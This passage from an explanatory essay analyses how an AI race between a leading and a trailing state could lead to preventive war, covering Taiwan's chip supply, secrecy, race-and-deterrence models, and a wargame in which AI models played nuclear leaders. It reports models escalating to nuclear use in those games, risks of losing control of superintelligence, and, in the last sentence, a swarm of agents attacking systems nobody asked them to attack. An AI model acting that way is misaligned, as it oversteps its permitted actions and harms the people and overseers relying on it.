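Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. No state has ever started a war with a nuclear-armed rival to stop its weapons programme. The closest case is the Soviet Union's dispute with China in 1969. After fighting broke out on their border that March, Soviet officials hinted that they might attack China's nuclear sites, and a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react. China had tested its first bomb less than five years earlier and had few weapons that could reach Soviet territory.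 The Soviet Union still did not attack, though fear of a long ground war and American disapproval may have mattered as much as the Chinese bomb.

Rendall and colleagues think a state might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did in 1962 to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba. They consider this especially likely if the rival's AI were clearly improving itself very fast. However, they find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over something that looks as harmless as writing software, and leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction.

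### Would the leader strike instead?

In all the attacks on Iraq, Syria and Iran, the stronger side was trying to stop a weaker one from catching up. Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine three AI scenarios in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper. They conclude that the probability of war is low, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on human-level AI than to prevent one. A leader with such AI also has better means of attack, including cyberweapons, and its target does not yet have comparable AI for defense. State A may therefore be more likely than B to strike first.

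Japan's position when it attacked the United States in 1941 was closer to B's. The American economy was several times larger than Japan's, and the United States was building a much bigger navy and had just cut off Japan's oil. Japanese leaders expected their chances to get worse the longer they waited. But they had no nuclear retaliation to fear, and they hoped quick victories would persuade the Americans to accept a settlement.

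Estimates of the danger differ mainly because analysts disagree about what leaders will believe. Hendrycks and colleagues expect governments to recognise superintelligence as a threat to their survival. The LessWrong post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory and argues that there is a significant risk of war before any state develops superintelligence. According to the newsletter Import AI, a later version of the RAND paper concludes that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. A warning about superintelligence meant to make governments careful could therefore also give them a reason to attack.

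### Taiwan

B could blockade or invade Taiwan to slow A's progress without attacking A's territory. Most AI chips are made in Taiwan, mainly by TSMC, so either action by China could cut off most of the American supply.

In the earlier hardware example, A had 60 units of compute after one year and B had 20, with A adding 50 a year and B adding 10. If a blockade then cut A off from its main supplier, so that it could add only 10 a year, A would have 80 units after two more years and B would have 40, a ratio of two to one instead of four to one. But A would keep the chips it already had, so a blockade would do little to stop an AI project within months of success. B would therefore have to act early, when it was least certain that A's lead would become decisive.

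Export controls may have left China with less to lose from such a move. It can no longer freely buy the best chips made in Taiwan, so a halt in production would hurt it less than the United States. It would still lose its supply of smuggled Nvidia chips, which are also made in Taiwan. Nor could China count on capturing working factories, since they depend on Dutch machines, foreign materials and engineers who might flee.

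China claims Taiwan for reasons much older than AI, and a war would severely disrupt its trade, so chips alone are unlikely to cause an invasion. But they raise the stakes of a dispute that could already lead to war. Official American policy has left open whether the United States would fight for the island since their defence treaty ended in 1979, although President Biden said more than once that it would. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war. Delaney adds that a Chinese attack on data centres in the United States would seem less outlandish once American and Chinese forces were fighting.

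The United States can make itself less vulnerable by moving chip production home, but B may then think its opportunity to strike is closing. A blockade of Taiwan in 2027 would hurt American AI more than one in 2035, after new factories had opened elsewhere. If Chinese leaders care mainly about the AI balance, the years before those factories open are the most dangerous. TSMC was already making wafers for Nvidia's leading chips in Arizona in late 2025, but it still had to send them to Taiwan for packaging.

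## What happens when a rival cannot see how far ahead the leader is?

State B, the laggard, can respond only to the lead it thinks state A has. A could correct B's beliefs, but Green and Long (2020) describe a trade-off in *Conceal or Reveal?*. A has to reveal a military capability to deter B or win concessions with it, but doing so gives B a chance to find a countermeasure. In *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, Green and Long (2017) cite the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life on Earth if anyone attacks the country with nuclear weapons. The machine deters nobody because the Soviets have not told anyone about it.

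Most weapons, such as a new tank, still work after an enemy learns about them, but a way of hacking missiles may fail once their owner repairs the flaw. For this reason, the US Navy kept quiet in the 1960s about how well it could track Soviet submarines. A spy ring eventually told Moscow, and the Americans needed years to recover even part of their advantage.

Green and Long advise hiding a capability that is hard to replace and easy to counter. According to East German intelligence, the United States had a programme called CANOPY WING in the early 1980s for interfering with Soviet military command. The Soviets could probably have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily, so Washington had good reason to keep it secret. In 1983, however, Washington revealed its intercepts of Soviet air defence radio to prove that Moscow was lying about shooting down a Korean airliner. The intercepts were useful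 but hardly unique, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist changing their communications.

### Showing the result and hiding the method

B might respond to A's classified AI research by copying the method instead of countering it. A can try to avoid this by showing what its AI does without explaining how. The United States did something similar with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, letting the Soviets learn that the technology worked while feeding them false details about it. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system that could defeat stealth. Holmes (2020) likewise recommends in *Article Review 145* revealing what a weapon can do while withholding the technical data.

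A could have its AI solve a hard mathematical problem whose answer anyone can check. The earlier case of o1 and DeepSeek suggests that even this would help B, because a rival that knows something is possible will search harder for it. Ding (2026) notes in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* that OpenAI began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

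A flaw in B's computer systems is worse suited to a demonstration because, as with any cyber threat, proving that the flaw exists helps B repair it.

Secrecy also makes a lead harder for A to use. The United States tells very few people about its most sensitive programmes to protect them, so the officials who negotiate with B might not know what A can do. Green and Long report that even in classified war games, players may have to take secret weapons on trust, and one participant called them "magic pixie dust". Holmes adds that a weapon nobody has practised with may fail when its owner needs it.

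### What outsiders can see

Chips are the most visible part of an AI lead. A data centre with hundreds of thousands of them uses about as much power as a small city, and satellites can photograph the power lines, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Cooling equipment distinguishes data centres from other buildings. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that outsiders can still detect most sites with the computing power of 10,000 H100s, but that smaller ones are much harder to find.

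Public records leave large gaps. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but has identified the buildings that house only 15% of the total. Intelligence agencies presumably know more. A could try to hide a site's power supply. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calculates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, which the reactors on some aircraft carriers could supply. But such a site would have less than a tenth of Colossus 2's capacity, so A would struggle to hide a project as large as the biggest public ones.

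Even if B knew exactly how many chips A had, it could not be sure how far ahead A was. In the earlier example, the same hardware gave A a total advantage of fourfold to 36-fold, depending on how long A's methods stayed secret. B also could not tell from the outside whether A was using the chips to design weapons or to answer customers' questions.

B would get more warning of the forces A needs for a disarming strike, because it could watch A launch satellites, test interceptors and build underwater sensors over several years. But Winter-Levy and Lalwani worry about AI that gets more out of data A already collects, and B might see no sign of that improvement. B might then fear that A had made it even without evidence, since B would expect to see none either way.

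States can also look for clues in what a rival's AI scientists do professionally, as Hendrycks and colleagues suggest. If specialists in submarine acoustics joined an AI laboratory, for instance, B could guess at its plans. A fall in publications can reveal a secret project, as it did to Flerov in 1942, but it doesn't show whether the project is succeeding. This clue is also weaker in AI, because American companies stopped publishing many of their methods for commercial reasons.

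A's public models give B a minimum estimate of A's ability. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models an AI race in which rivals see a developer's internal progress only after it deploys the result. If A keeps its best models classified, B loses its most direct measure of the gap.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that China can probably monitor American AI development more easily than the United States can monitor China's, because security at American laboratories is lax and an open society is easier to spy on. American analysts can study the models that Chinese companies release openly, but would find it harder than their Chinese counterparts to get spies into the other country's companies.

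### False alarms and missed breakthroughs

A rival that cannot see the leader's progress clearly may miss a real breakthrough or react to one that never happened. The AI Frontiers article gives an example of each, with the United States watching China. China might stockpile chips for a national cloud computing service, and American officials might misread this as a sign of a breakthrough and sabotage its data centres. China might then retaliate. Or American spies might overlook a powerful new design for AI models, and China might reach superintelligence first.

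Iraq's nuclear programme was both underestimated and overestimated. International inspectors largely missed it before the 1991 Gulf War, and the United States invaded in 2003 over a programme that no longer existed. Allison and Herzog (2025) observe in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that detection methods tend to improve in jumps after failures like the one before 1991, while the technology for hiding a project improves more steadily. If the same is true of AI, B's ability to see A's progress could get worse for years before a surprise makes B invest in better detection.

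Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised by DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025. Its developers attributed its low cost partly to better algorithms, which rivals could not have detected by counting data centres. But the case is weaker evidence of hidden progress than it seems, because DeepSeek had publicly released a preview of R1 two months earlier and the officials had missed it.

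The harm from a false alarm depends on how B responds. If B covers its roads with mesh and builds decoys, it wastes some money and may make its deterrent safer, but if it bombs a data centre, it may start a war. If B misses a real breakthrough, it could lose its independence, or lose very little if its nuclear forces would survive anyway.

Secrecy affects how B weighs these errors. In the earlier example where B loses 0.15 from war, B attacks if it thinks there is more than a 37.5% chance that A's lead will become decisive. Suppose B's intelligence service gives a false alarm 10% of the time when A has made no breakthrough. The table shows what B should believe with and without an alarm.

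| B's estimate beforehand | Real breakthroughs B's service detects | B's estimate after an alarm | B's estimate after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 67% | 5% |
| 20% | 30% | 43% | 16% |
| 50% | 80% | 89% | 18% |
| 50% | 30% | 75% | 44% |

If B starts out thinking a breakthrough is unlikely, hiding one protects A, because B attacks only after an alarm and hiding cuts A's chance of setting one off from 80% to 30%. If B is already suspicious, hiding a breakthrough makes an attack more likely. In the last row, B attacks even after silence, because its service misses so many breakthroughs that silence barely reassures it. B would then be certain to attack even if A had made no breakthrough, compared with a 10% chance if B could see well.

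Deception makes A's silence even less reassuring to B. The AI Frontiers article notes that a state may spread false information to make its AI look worse than it is, so that rivals don't sabotage it. B knows this and will discount evidence that A is behind schedule. Spying could give B a more accurate view of A's progress, but A cannot easily tell whether a spy has come to measure that progress or to steal its methods. Analysts within one government may also read the same evidence differently, as *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* notes.

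A suspected breakthrough can also set off the fear of being struck first that worried Schelling, even if neither state has made one.

### Does knowing a rival's position make a race safer?

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, found that more knowledge of a rival's capabilities can make an AI race more dangerous. Their danger is an accident caused by haste, and their model has no preventive attacks. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1:

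score = capability − safety

The team with the highest score builds the first AI. The probability that the AI works equals that team's safety level, and if it fails, it causes a disaster for everyone. A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e measures the enmity between them. When μ is high, skill matters more than taking risks. The table shows results from the paper's formulas for two teams with e = 1, so each considers the other's success as bad as a disaster.

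| Maximum capability (μ) | Disaster risk if nobody knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If each team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

When both teams know each other's capability, the leader's safety level depends on the gap between them. A leader that is 0.3 ahead sets its safety at 0.3 and accepts a 70% chance of disaster. If it took more care, its rival would gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking it. When each team knows only its own capability, a strong team expects to win and can be careful. The risk is then high only if both teams are weak. When μ is large, two teams are less likely to both be weak than to be close in capability.

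The safest column, in which teams don't even know their own capability, was meant to resemble AI research in 2013, when nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. It fits less well now that developers constantly test their models. The ranking of the other two columns can also reverse. If e is 0.5 and μ is 1, the risk is 42% when both capabilities are public and 56% when they are private.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop the assumption that the highest score always wins. They add luck through a quantity called decisiveness, m:

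chance that A wins = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−m × A's lead in score))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not enmity. In the paper's main illustration, public information is more dangerous than private information only when m is above about 6. At that level, a lead of 0.1 gives A a 65% chance of winning, and a lead of 0.5 gives it 95%. At lower values of m, luck matters more, so a small lead is not worth a large risk. States that learn they are far apart then compete less, and this benefit outweighs the danger when they learn they are close.

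With AI, telling both states that they are nearly level could therefore make them reckless if growth speeds up so much that a small lead decides the race, but it would probably make them more careful if research remains slow and unpredictable.

Emery-Xu and colleagues support their model with Cold War cases. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, and the United States rushed to launch its own less than four months later. Khrushchev also boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviets were far ahead, so the Americans built quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviets had four. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race.

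The missile race is a clear case of a false alarm, but it is harder to use as a test of the model. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat it as a race with hidden capabilities and the space race as one with public capabilities. But a modified long-range missile carried Sputnik into orbit, and Americans drew conclusions about Soviet missiles from the satellite. Because the two races overlapped in this way, comparing them cannot separate the effects of public and private information.

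In Ding's model of competing companies, a laboratory that warns the public about a dangerous AI capability also reveals that it may be ahead. The news gives the rival a reason to speed up if it can still close the gap, but discourages it from investing if the lead is insurmountable. In Ding's numerical example, the rival speeds up after 61% of public warnings. This falls to 8% if laboratories can also warn defenders confidentially. A state that announces a cryptographic weakness faces the same problem of helping defenders without prompting its rival to speed up.

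None of these models lets B attack A to stop the race. Hiding a lead might reduce the temptation to cut corners on safety but still provoke the preventive attack in the last row of the earlier table.

### Would faster progress bring clarity?

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the period before AGI arrives, when states know that powerful AI is coming but can't tell what their rivals have, so they assume the worst. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between Washington and Moscow contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A faster race would shorten the period before AGI. Once AGI arrived, it might help governments predict how a rival would interpret a blockade or a threat.

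Kreps assumes that governments can see test results, the scale of training and other signs of progress. The argument is much weaker if A classifies its research, because fast progress would give B less time to find out what A had built. Kreps also accepts that a state could put itself at a disadvantage by becoming more open while its rival stays secret. In the same collection, Miles Brundage argues that speed itself is dangerous because competitors cut corners on safety and security.

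Which of them is right depends on how much speed raises the yearly risk. If the uncertain period lasts ten years, with a 2% risk of war each year, the total risk is about 18%. Shortening it to two years cuts the total to 4% if the yearly risk stays the same. But if haste raises the yearly risk to 10%, the total is 19%, about the same as over ten years. Neither Kreps nor Brundage offers figures that could settle this.

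### When openness calms a rival and when it alarms it

Openness calms B when A's lead is smaller or less threatening than B feared. In 1961 American officials stopped fearing a Soviet missile lead when they learned it did not exist, though they still went on to build about 1,000 missiles by 1965. In October 1961, Deputy Defense Secretary Roswell Gilpatric announced that even after a surprise attack, the United States could hit back at least as hard as the Soviets could strike first. Many historians think this exposure of Soviet weakness alarmed Moscow and was one of the reasons Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba.

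A display of ability whose military value is unclear can also alarm a rival. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the world's best players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers consistently treated DeepMind's ability as part of American state power, according to a study that Patell and Guest cite. A government that sees a rival's companies this way may find even a commercial product threatening.

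B would find it more reassuring to learn what A's AI cannot do, or that A is not building the forces for a disarming strike. Evidence that A's lead will be decisive would make B feel less secure, because B can settle for a promise it only half believes while it still doubts that the lead will be decisive.

To reassure B, A would have to show it convincing evidence without revealing its methods or where its weak points are. Katzke and Futerman describe this as a trade-off between transparency and security. It is why reassurance usually depends on agreed inspections instead of voluntary displays. A also has to report progress that would alarm B, because if it reports only when it has little to hide, B will learn to treat silence as a warning. Regular reports avoid this problem while they continue, but A has the strongest reason to stop them when it is close to a decisive lead and B can still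 attack.

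## Is a race between unequal states less stable?

An unequal race could be more stable than an even one, because a state that cannot catch up may stop trying. It could also be more dangerous, because the trailing state, B, may attack while it still can, or the leading state, A, may become strong enough to attack B.

### When an arms race settles down

The English physicist Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker who had driven ambulances in the First World War, published the classic model of an arms race in 1939. Two equations give the change in each state's arms over time:

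change in A's arms = k × B's arms − a × A's arms + g

change in B's arms = m × A's arms − b × B's arms + h

The numbers k and m measure how many arms each state adds because its rival has them. The numbers a and b measure how much the burden of its existing forces restrains each state. The numbers g and h represent the ambitions and grievances that would make each state arm even if its rival had no arms.

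Suppose the race has settled and B then adds one unit. A adds k ÷ a units before its own restraint stops it, and B answers each of those with m ÷ b more. Every full round therefore multiplies the original unit by (k × m) ÷ (a × b). The additions shrink and the race settles only if

a × b > k × m

so restraint on both sides, multiplied together, must outweigh reaction.

If k and m are 0.5, a and b are 1, and g and h are 10, each state settles at 20 units. If AI then makes weapons cheaper for A and A's restraint falls to 0.5, A settles at 60 units and B at 40, although B's parameters have not changed. If A's restraint falls to 0.25, the two sides of the condition are equal and the race never settles. Pimpale forecasts military hardware at a tenth of its present cost, which would be a change of this kind.

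In this model, an unequal race can be more stable than an even one, because B can end the race by giving up. If B's reaction falls from 0.5 to 0.1 while A's restraint stays at 0.25, A settles at 75 units and B at 17.5.

Richardson tested the equations on the defence budgets of the two European alliances before 1914. The yearly increase in the combined budget rose almost in a straight line with its size, as the equations predict, but he had only four increases to compare. The equations also leave out strategy; Richardson said they described what people would do if they did not stop to think. They can show that the arsenals stop growing at 75 and 17.5, but not whether A could then destroy B's arsenal.

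### When an attack becomes possible

In 1984 the economists Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito studied that danger with a graph that plots state A's missiles on one axis and state B's on the other. In one region, each state would have enough missiles left after an attack to inflict unacceptable damage in return, so each deters the other. In other regions, one state could attack and expect only retaliation it was willing to bear.

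Suppose A destroys, on average, one of B's missiles for every two it fires. B deters A if at least 100 of B's missiles would survive an attack, and A is willing to attack if no more than 20 would. The same numbers apply to an attack by B on A. Both states start with 300 missiles, and then only A builds more.

| A's missiles | B's missiles left after an attack | Position on the graph |
|---|---|---|
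| 300 | 150 | Each deters the other |
| 400 | 100 | B can only just deter A |
| 500 | 50 | B no longer reliably deters A, but A still has much to fear |
| 560 | 20 | A can attack |

B can stay in the safe region by adding one missile for every two that A adds beyond 400. The risk of war therefore depends on the path of the race as well as its speed. If both states build up in step from 300 missiles each, they stay safe. If both cut their arsenals to 30 each, an attack by either would leave the other with only 15, so each could attack and would have reason to fear the other.

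AI could let A undermine B's deterrent without building more missiles. Suppose each state has 300 missiles, and better tracking lets each of A's missiles destroy 0.95 of B's instead of 0.5. An attack by A would then leave B with 15 missiles, and B would need 85 more to deter A again. If each side's missiles could destroy one of the other's, the two states could not both deter each other, whatever the size of their arsenals. Submarines that A cannot find have the opposite effect, because they reduce the number of B's weapons that each of A's can destroy.

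The graph shows when a state can attack but doesn't show whether it wants to. For example, the United States once had a nuclear monopoly but did not use it to attack the Soviet Union. The graph also assumes that both governments know their relative positions, and an AI lead would make that less likely.

### Why fear of catastrophe might not stop a race

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, compares the decision to launch a nuclear first strike with the decision to deploy a powerful AI first. In the nuclear case, A gains a prize V if the strike disarms B, which happens with probability π. If it fails, A suffers a loss D from retaliation. The strike costs I either way, and waiting is worth 0. A strikes only if

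π × V − (1 − π) × D − I > 0

so the smallest prize that makes a strike worthwhile is

V* = (I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π

With I = 1 and D = 100, V* is 102 when the strike has a 50% chance of working and about 12 when it has a 90% chance. An AI lead that improved A's odds this much would make a first strike attractive for a prize about an eighth as large. Making nuclear war worse has the opposite effect, since a larger D raises V*.

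In the AI case, π is the chance that the AI stays under human control. If it does not, both states suffer D, whichever deployed it. Tan assumes that if A holds back, B will deploy an equally risky AI. A therefore faces the same expected loss from catastrophe whether it leads or follows, so that loss does not affect its choice. If the loser gets none of the prize, A deploys first whenever V is above I ÷ π.

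| Chance of success (π) | Smallest prize worth a nuclear first strike | Smallest prize worth deploying AI first |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 102 | 2 |
| 90% | 12.2 | 1.1 |
| 99% | 2.0 | 1.0 |

If an AI is worth 50 and has a 50% chance of staying under control, A expects to lose 26 by deploying it and 50 by letting B deploy instead. A therefore deploys, although both states would be better off if neither did. Tan calls the range of values of the AI where this happens the "suicide region". In this example it runs from 2 to 102, but if the catastrophe were ten times worse, it would run from 2 to 1,002.

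The result depends on the assumption that B will deploy even if A does not. If A's restraint meant that nobody deployed, waiting would be worth 0, as in the nuclear case, and the threshold would return to 102. Tan defends the assumption by modelling a race already under way, and contrasts this approach with a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which states first choose whether to race. In the RAND model, cooperation can last if the harm from losing control exceeds the advantage of being first.

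The incentive to deploy first also depends on the winner taking the whole prize. If the loser kept 40% of the benefits, the smallest prize that would justify deploying with a 50% chance of control would rise from 2 to 10. If the loser kept half, no prize would be large enough to justify going first.

A state that thinks its rival is less careful has an extra reason to hurry. Suppose A believes its own AI has a 60% chance of staying under control and B's has only a 50% chance. If the harm from losing control is D = 100, going first is worth an extra 10 to A, enough to make A deploy an AI that has no other value to it. This incentive grows with D, so a greater fear of catastrophe would make A hurry more.

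Tan's two states are otherwise equal, but the paper also considers what happens when they can monitor each other. If A can confirm that B is years from having such an AI, A can take its time over safety. But B, seeing that A is close, may rush out an unsafe AI of its own.

### When a halt serves both states

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that a state's own interest can also favour stopping. In their model, each state either races or pauses, and a racer that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence. They based this figure partly on a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction.

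A safe win is worth 1, and both states lose C in a catastrophe, where C can be larger than 1. The loser of a safe race gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A state that races is more likely to win if its rival has paused. Between equal states, for example, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 82% in the version with little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence.

The table applies the paper's formulas to that version, with the winner taking everything (W = 1). In the unequal race, A has a 90% chance of winning if both states follow the same policy.

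| Cost of catastrophe (C) | Equal states | Unequal states |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Both race | Both race |
| 1.2 | Both race | A pauses, B races |
| 3 | Both race or both pause | A pauses, B races |
| 6 | Both race or both pause | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

Inequality makes a joint pause harder when C is about 1.6 to 3.7. Equal states in that range could agree to pause, but if the states are unequal, B would break the agreement because racing raises its chance of winning from 10% to 33%. When C is about 3.7 to 8.9, inequality makes a pause easier. Equal states would each pause only if they trusted the other to do the same, but if the states are unequal, A would pause whatever B did, and B would then pause too.

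The risk of catastrophe follows a similar pattern. It is 15% if both states race but only 5% if A pauses and B races, because A will probably still win. An unequal race can therefore be safer for the world even when it gives B a reason to cheat.

A "pause" in these formulas means development with the greatest possible care, and one state still wins. B has little to gain from it, since B will probably lose and get nothing even if development is safe. A real ban that kept both states from winning might suit B better. B also does better if the loser gets a share of the benefits. With a 30% share, B is willing to join a pause once C reaches about 2.3 instead of 3.7.

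| Assumption | Tan | Roussel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Winner's gain | Almost everything in the main case | Anything from no advantage to everything |
| Cost of losing control | Equal for both, with no upper limit | Equal for both, and possibly larger than the prize |
| Effect of holding back | None on the risk, because the rival deploys anyway | Lowers the risk, because the careful state may win or the rival may pause |

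The two papers therefore disagree mainly about whether one state's restraint can change the outcome. Tan's assumption fits the last weeks of a race, when A believes B is about to deploy. Roussel and colleagues' assumption better fits an earlier stage, when each government can still choose a policy and see whether the other follows it.

The cost that matters is the one leaders perceive. Roussel and colleagues think this perceived cost is rising, citing the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023 and a poll in which 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until it was shown to be safe. But Rendall and colleagues find that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would share human goals. Public worry has not so far made the US government act as though C were high.

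### Does racing defeat itself?

Katzke and Futerman argue that the usual case for racing undermines itself. If superintelligence would be as decisive as supporters of racing say, the United States would have to avoid three dangers to benefit from winning.

1. Its rivals might start a war to stop the project.
2. It might lose control of the AI. An AI with a decisive advantage would probably have had to improve very fast, leaving little time to develop ways of controlling it.
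3. The few people who controlled the AI might seize power at home. An American project could then destroy the democracy it was meant to protect.

If A had an 80% chance of getting past each danger, it would get past all three only about half the time. Secrecy does little to help A. If B's spies can steal the work, B keeps up and A gains nothing by racing, but if they can't, B has more reason to attack.

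Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and the one it leaves behind gets 0. With these values, a state should hold back if it sees more than an 11% chance that the other will too.

The conclusion is weaker for a state with a big lead. If A expected to win safely and valued racing alone at 9, it would need to be more than 50% sure of B's restraint before holding back itself. If it valued racing alone at 10 or more, no amount of trust would be enough to justify restraint. A supporter of racing can therefore accept the logic of the trust dilemma but dispute the values assigned to the outcomes.

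The "triple risk" that Rendall and colleagues describe overlaps with this list, but their first risk is that the United States loses. They see little public evidence that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, so an American sprint could create the competitor it was meant to defeat. Their second risk is war. They add that a weaker state losing ground might let AI make some nuclear launch decisions, which would make its retaliation more certain but an accidental launch more likely.

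The third risk is losing control of AI. In a 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. A race would make joint safety research harder and encourage developers to cut corners.

Those who favour racing have a strong reply if China will build superintelligence anyway. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued that a one-sided halt would hand China an enormous advantage, and noted that Alibaba's chief executive had announced a plan to build superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example in which racing makes sense. In it, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own AI if it races, and a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if it holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it races.

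But the example leaves out war. If racing also brought a 15% chance of a disastrous war, the total risk of racing would be 23.5%, and holding back would be safer. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to 5% would make holding back safer even if racing carried no risk of war.

Aschenbrenner offers a different defence, that a country well ahead can use part of its lead for safety work, whereas two countries level with each other have no time to spare for it. The earlier model by Armstrong and colleagues supports this, since its leader takes more care as the gap widens. Rendall and colleagues answer that the plan works only if China does not attack first and the American government actually uses its lead for safety. The lead also has to be long enough, and a year of extra safety work would use up the whole American lead as it stood in late 2026.

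### Shifting power in crisis games

Some political scientists think equality is more dangerous than inequality. In *The War Ledger* (1980), A. F. K. Organski and Jacek Kugler examined major powers between 1860 and 1975. War broke out in five of the ten cases in which one power was overtaking another and in none of the other ten. These cases suggest that B is most dangerous to A when it is overtaking A, not when it is far behind, but they involve only a few separate wars, all fought before nuclear weapons could deter an attack.

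Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested ideas like this by having AI models play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all since superseded, played 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once. One state had better technology and 1,944 nuclear warheads, while the other had a larger army and 347 warheads.

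On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move and announced what they intended to do. Each then chose its real action without seeing the other's choice. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Once a model reached the nuclear options, the program sometimes replaced its choice with a more extreme one to simulate an accident.

At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games. Nuclear threats and attacks made the opponent de-escalate only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, even when losing badly.

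Two of the seven scenarios described one state as a rising power and the other as a leader in decline. In every game with these scenarios, Payne found models reasoning that they should act before the balance shifted. The rising power's reason was to seize its chance, and the declining power's was that weakness would invite challenges elsewhere.

This looks like the reasoning behind preventive war, but much of that reasoning came from the instructions. They told the rising power that this was its moment and warned the declining one that backing down would set off challenges around the world. The shift in power was also only described in the text, since neither state's forces grew during a game.

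Deadlines made a bigger difference. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models without a deadline, usually because it showed restraint while its opponent escalated. It won six of the eight games with a deadline, a fixed turn on which the side that was behind would lose. In one game it held back for 18 turns and then, on the nineteenth, chose a large nuclear attack, which the program's accident rule turned into all-out war. A lagging state that expects the leader's advantage to become permanent on a known date would face similar pressure. However, the games with deadlines used different scenarios, and in some of them the players were also told that their country's survival was at stake, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

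The scoring also encouraged escalation. The side that chose the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. Both players had a reason to use a nuclear weapon, because threats to destroy cities counted for less until one of them had done so. The 95% figure is therefore a poor guide to what real governments, or even AI advisers with different instructions, would do.

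Human players have also turned to force in games about an AI race. In *Intelligence Rising*, teams play governments and technology companies as AI becomes more powerful. Katzke and Futerman cite a 2024 paper by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, which reports that players who fell behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict. The paper draws on organisers' experience of 43 games. This evidence is more relevant to an AI lead than Payne's tournament, but it does not come from a controlled experiment, and players face no real-world consequences for starting a war.

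Planners can use such games to find moves they overlooked or to see how two sides misread the same signal. They can't use the games to estimate the probability of a real war, because the designers choose the rewards and the players risk nothing. AI players may also behave differently from human ones. Payne cites an earlier comparison by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. A better test of the effect of inequality would give the same players the same crisis several times and change only the size of the AI lead.

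## What could keep the balance or replace it?

Five kinds of proposal are meant to keep an AI lead from ending in war or domination. The table compares what each would require of the leader, state A, and the laggard, state B.

| Proposal | What A has to do | What B has to do | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a large lead and use it to set terms | Stay ahead while slowing down enough to be safe | Accept terms while its position gets worse | B catches up during the slowdown, or attacks first |
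| Protect nuclear forces | Tolerate B's preparations | Pay for them and finish in time | A mistakes them for preparations to attack |
| Promise restraint | Give up some freedom to use its AI | Believe promises it can only partly check | A breaks its word once it is dominant |
| Agree on verified limits | Open its data centres and accept limits on its chips | The same | Hidden chips or better algorithms |
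| Ride out the transition | Spend on resilience instead of outright victory | Nothing | B thinks A is preparing to race |

### Keeping a lead and slowing down

After the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Anthropic called for democracies to keep the lead in AI. In January 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe, as Semafor reported. By September, Amodei had concluded in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the leading companies must also slow down. His reasons were AI's growing role in building its successors and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

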